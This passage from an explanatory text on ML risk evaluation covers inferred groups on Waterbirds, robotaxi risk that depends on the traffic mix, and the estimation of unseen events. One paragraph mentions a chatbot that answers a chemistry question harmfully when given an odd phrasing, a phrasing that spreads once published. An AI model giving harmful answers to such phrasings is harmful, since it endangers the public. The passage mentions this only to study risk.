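Although the method infers groups for the training data, it still needs a validation set with true group labels. Wang and colleagues use those labels to refit the network's last layer, tune its settings and choose which version to keep. These steps account for much of the result. Across four variants on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. One variant was trained without the penalty, so the inferred groups had no influence on its training. It reached 90.7% after refitting, compared with 90.3% for the full method.

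Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for the real groups. If each real group is within total variation distance ρ of one of the inferred halves, its failure rate is at most the worse half's failure rate plus ρ. They don't measure ρ, but it must be at least 0.97 on the Waterbirds dataset. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training photographs, so they make up at most about 2.3% of either half, but 100% of their own group. The bound therefore adds at least 97 percentage points to the worse half's failure rate, which makes it useless as a guarantee.

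The same problem arises whenever an algorithm divides the data into a few large groups and the dangerous group is small. Inferred groups also depend on the network that produced them, so they can change after retraining, and a limit on their failure rates would then apply to different cases. They are more useful for finding problems. If people inspect the badly fitted examples and recognise a common feature, such as glare, they can use it to define a stable group and test the network on it.

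### When a group's risk depends on the mix

So far, the shares and the group risks have been separate quantities. But if other drivers grow more aggressive as robotaxis become common, the group risks are functions of the mixture, and the average becomes

R(w) = Σ_g w_g R_g(w).

Suppose taxis in snow increasingly get in each other's way, so that R_C grows in proportion to C's share c, from 2% at the nominal share of 2% to 4% if the share doubles. Group C then contributes c² to the average instead of 0.02c. If the extra snowy trips replace trips in A, the system reaches the threshold when C makes up about 2.95% of cases, compared with 4.4% when R_C is fixed.

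R(w) is no longer linear, so the corner argument fails, as it did for the assistant that causes harm only when consecutive requests differ in type.

A conservative solution is to find an upper bound on each group's risk over all of W and treat those bounds as fixed risks. If C can reach 4% of trips, its risk can reach 0.04, so C alone can contribute up to 0.0016, which exceeds the threshold. If the company caps C at 2.5% of trips and B at 12%, the bound on overall risk is about 0.00077 and the system passes. The company could operate within those caps, measure the risks again and then decide whether to expand. A small pilot can't provide this information, because fifty test cars in a large city only show how other drivers behave when robotaxis are rare.

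Deliberate misuse can have the same effect within a group. A chatbot might handle almost every chemistry question safely but give a harmful answer to one odd phrasing. Once someone publishes that phrasing, requests that use it may grow from almost none of the group to a large share.

### Cases missing from the data

No choice of groups can provide evidence about cases that the data don't contain. If an event never occurred in the data, its estimated rate is zero in every subpopulation, however small, just as it is under a cap on shares. A Wasserstein margin covers cases beyond the recorded ones, but only by assuming that the failure rate changes gradually with distance from them.

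The data can at least limit how common a missing condition could be. If 3,000 independent trips include no flooded road, we can say with 95% confidence that floods occur on less than about 0.1% of trips. If the taxi failed on every flooded road, those failures alone could bring the failure rate up to the threshold. To limit their possible contribution to a tenth of the threshold, we would need about 30,000 trips without a flood.

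A log can also miss many kinds of event besides floods. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the combined share of the missing kinds by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 60 kinds of event each appear once in a log of 30,000 trips, then about 0.2% of future trips from the same source will involve a kind that the log doesn't contain. If the taxi failed on half of those trips, they would add 0.001 to the average, which again equals the whole threshold.

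The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds, and it doesn't show how the taxi would behave. To learn that, they have to stage the events on a test track or in a simulator, and they can only stage events that someone has thought of.
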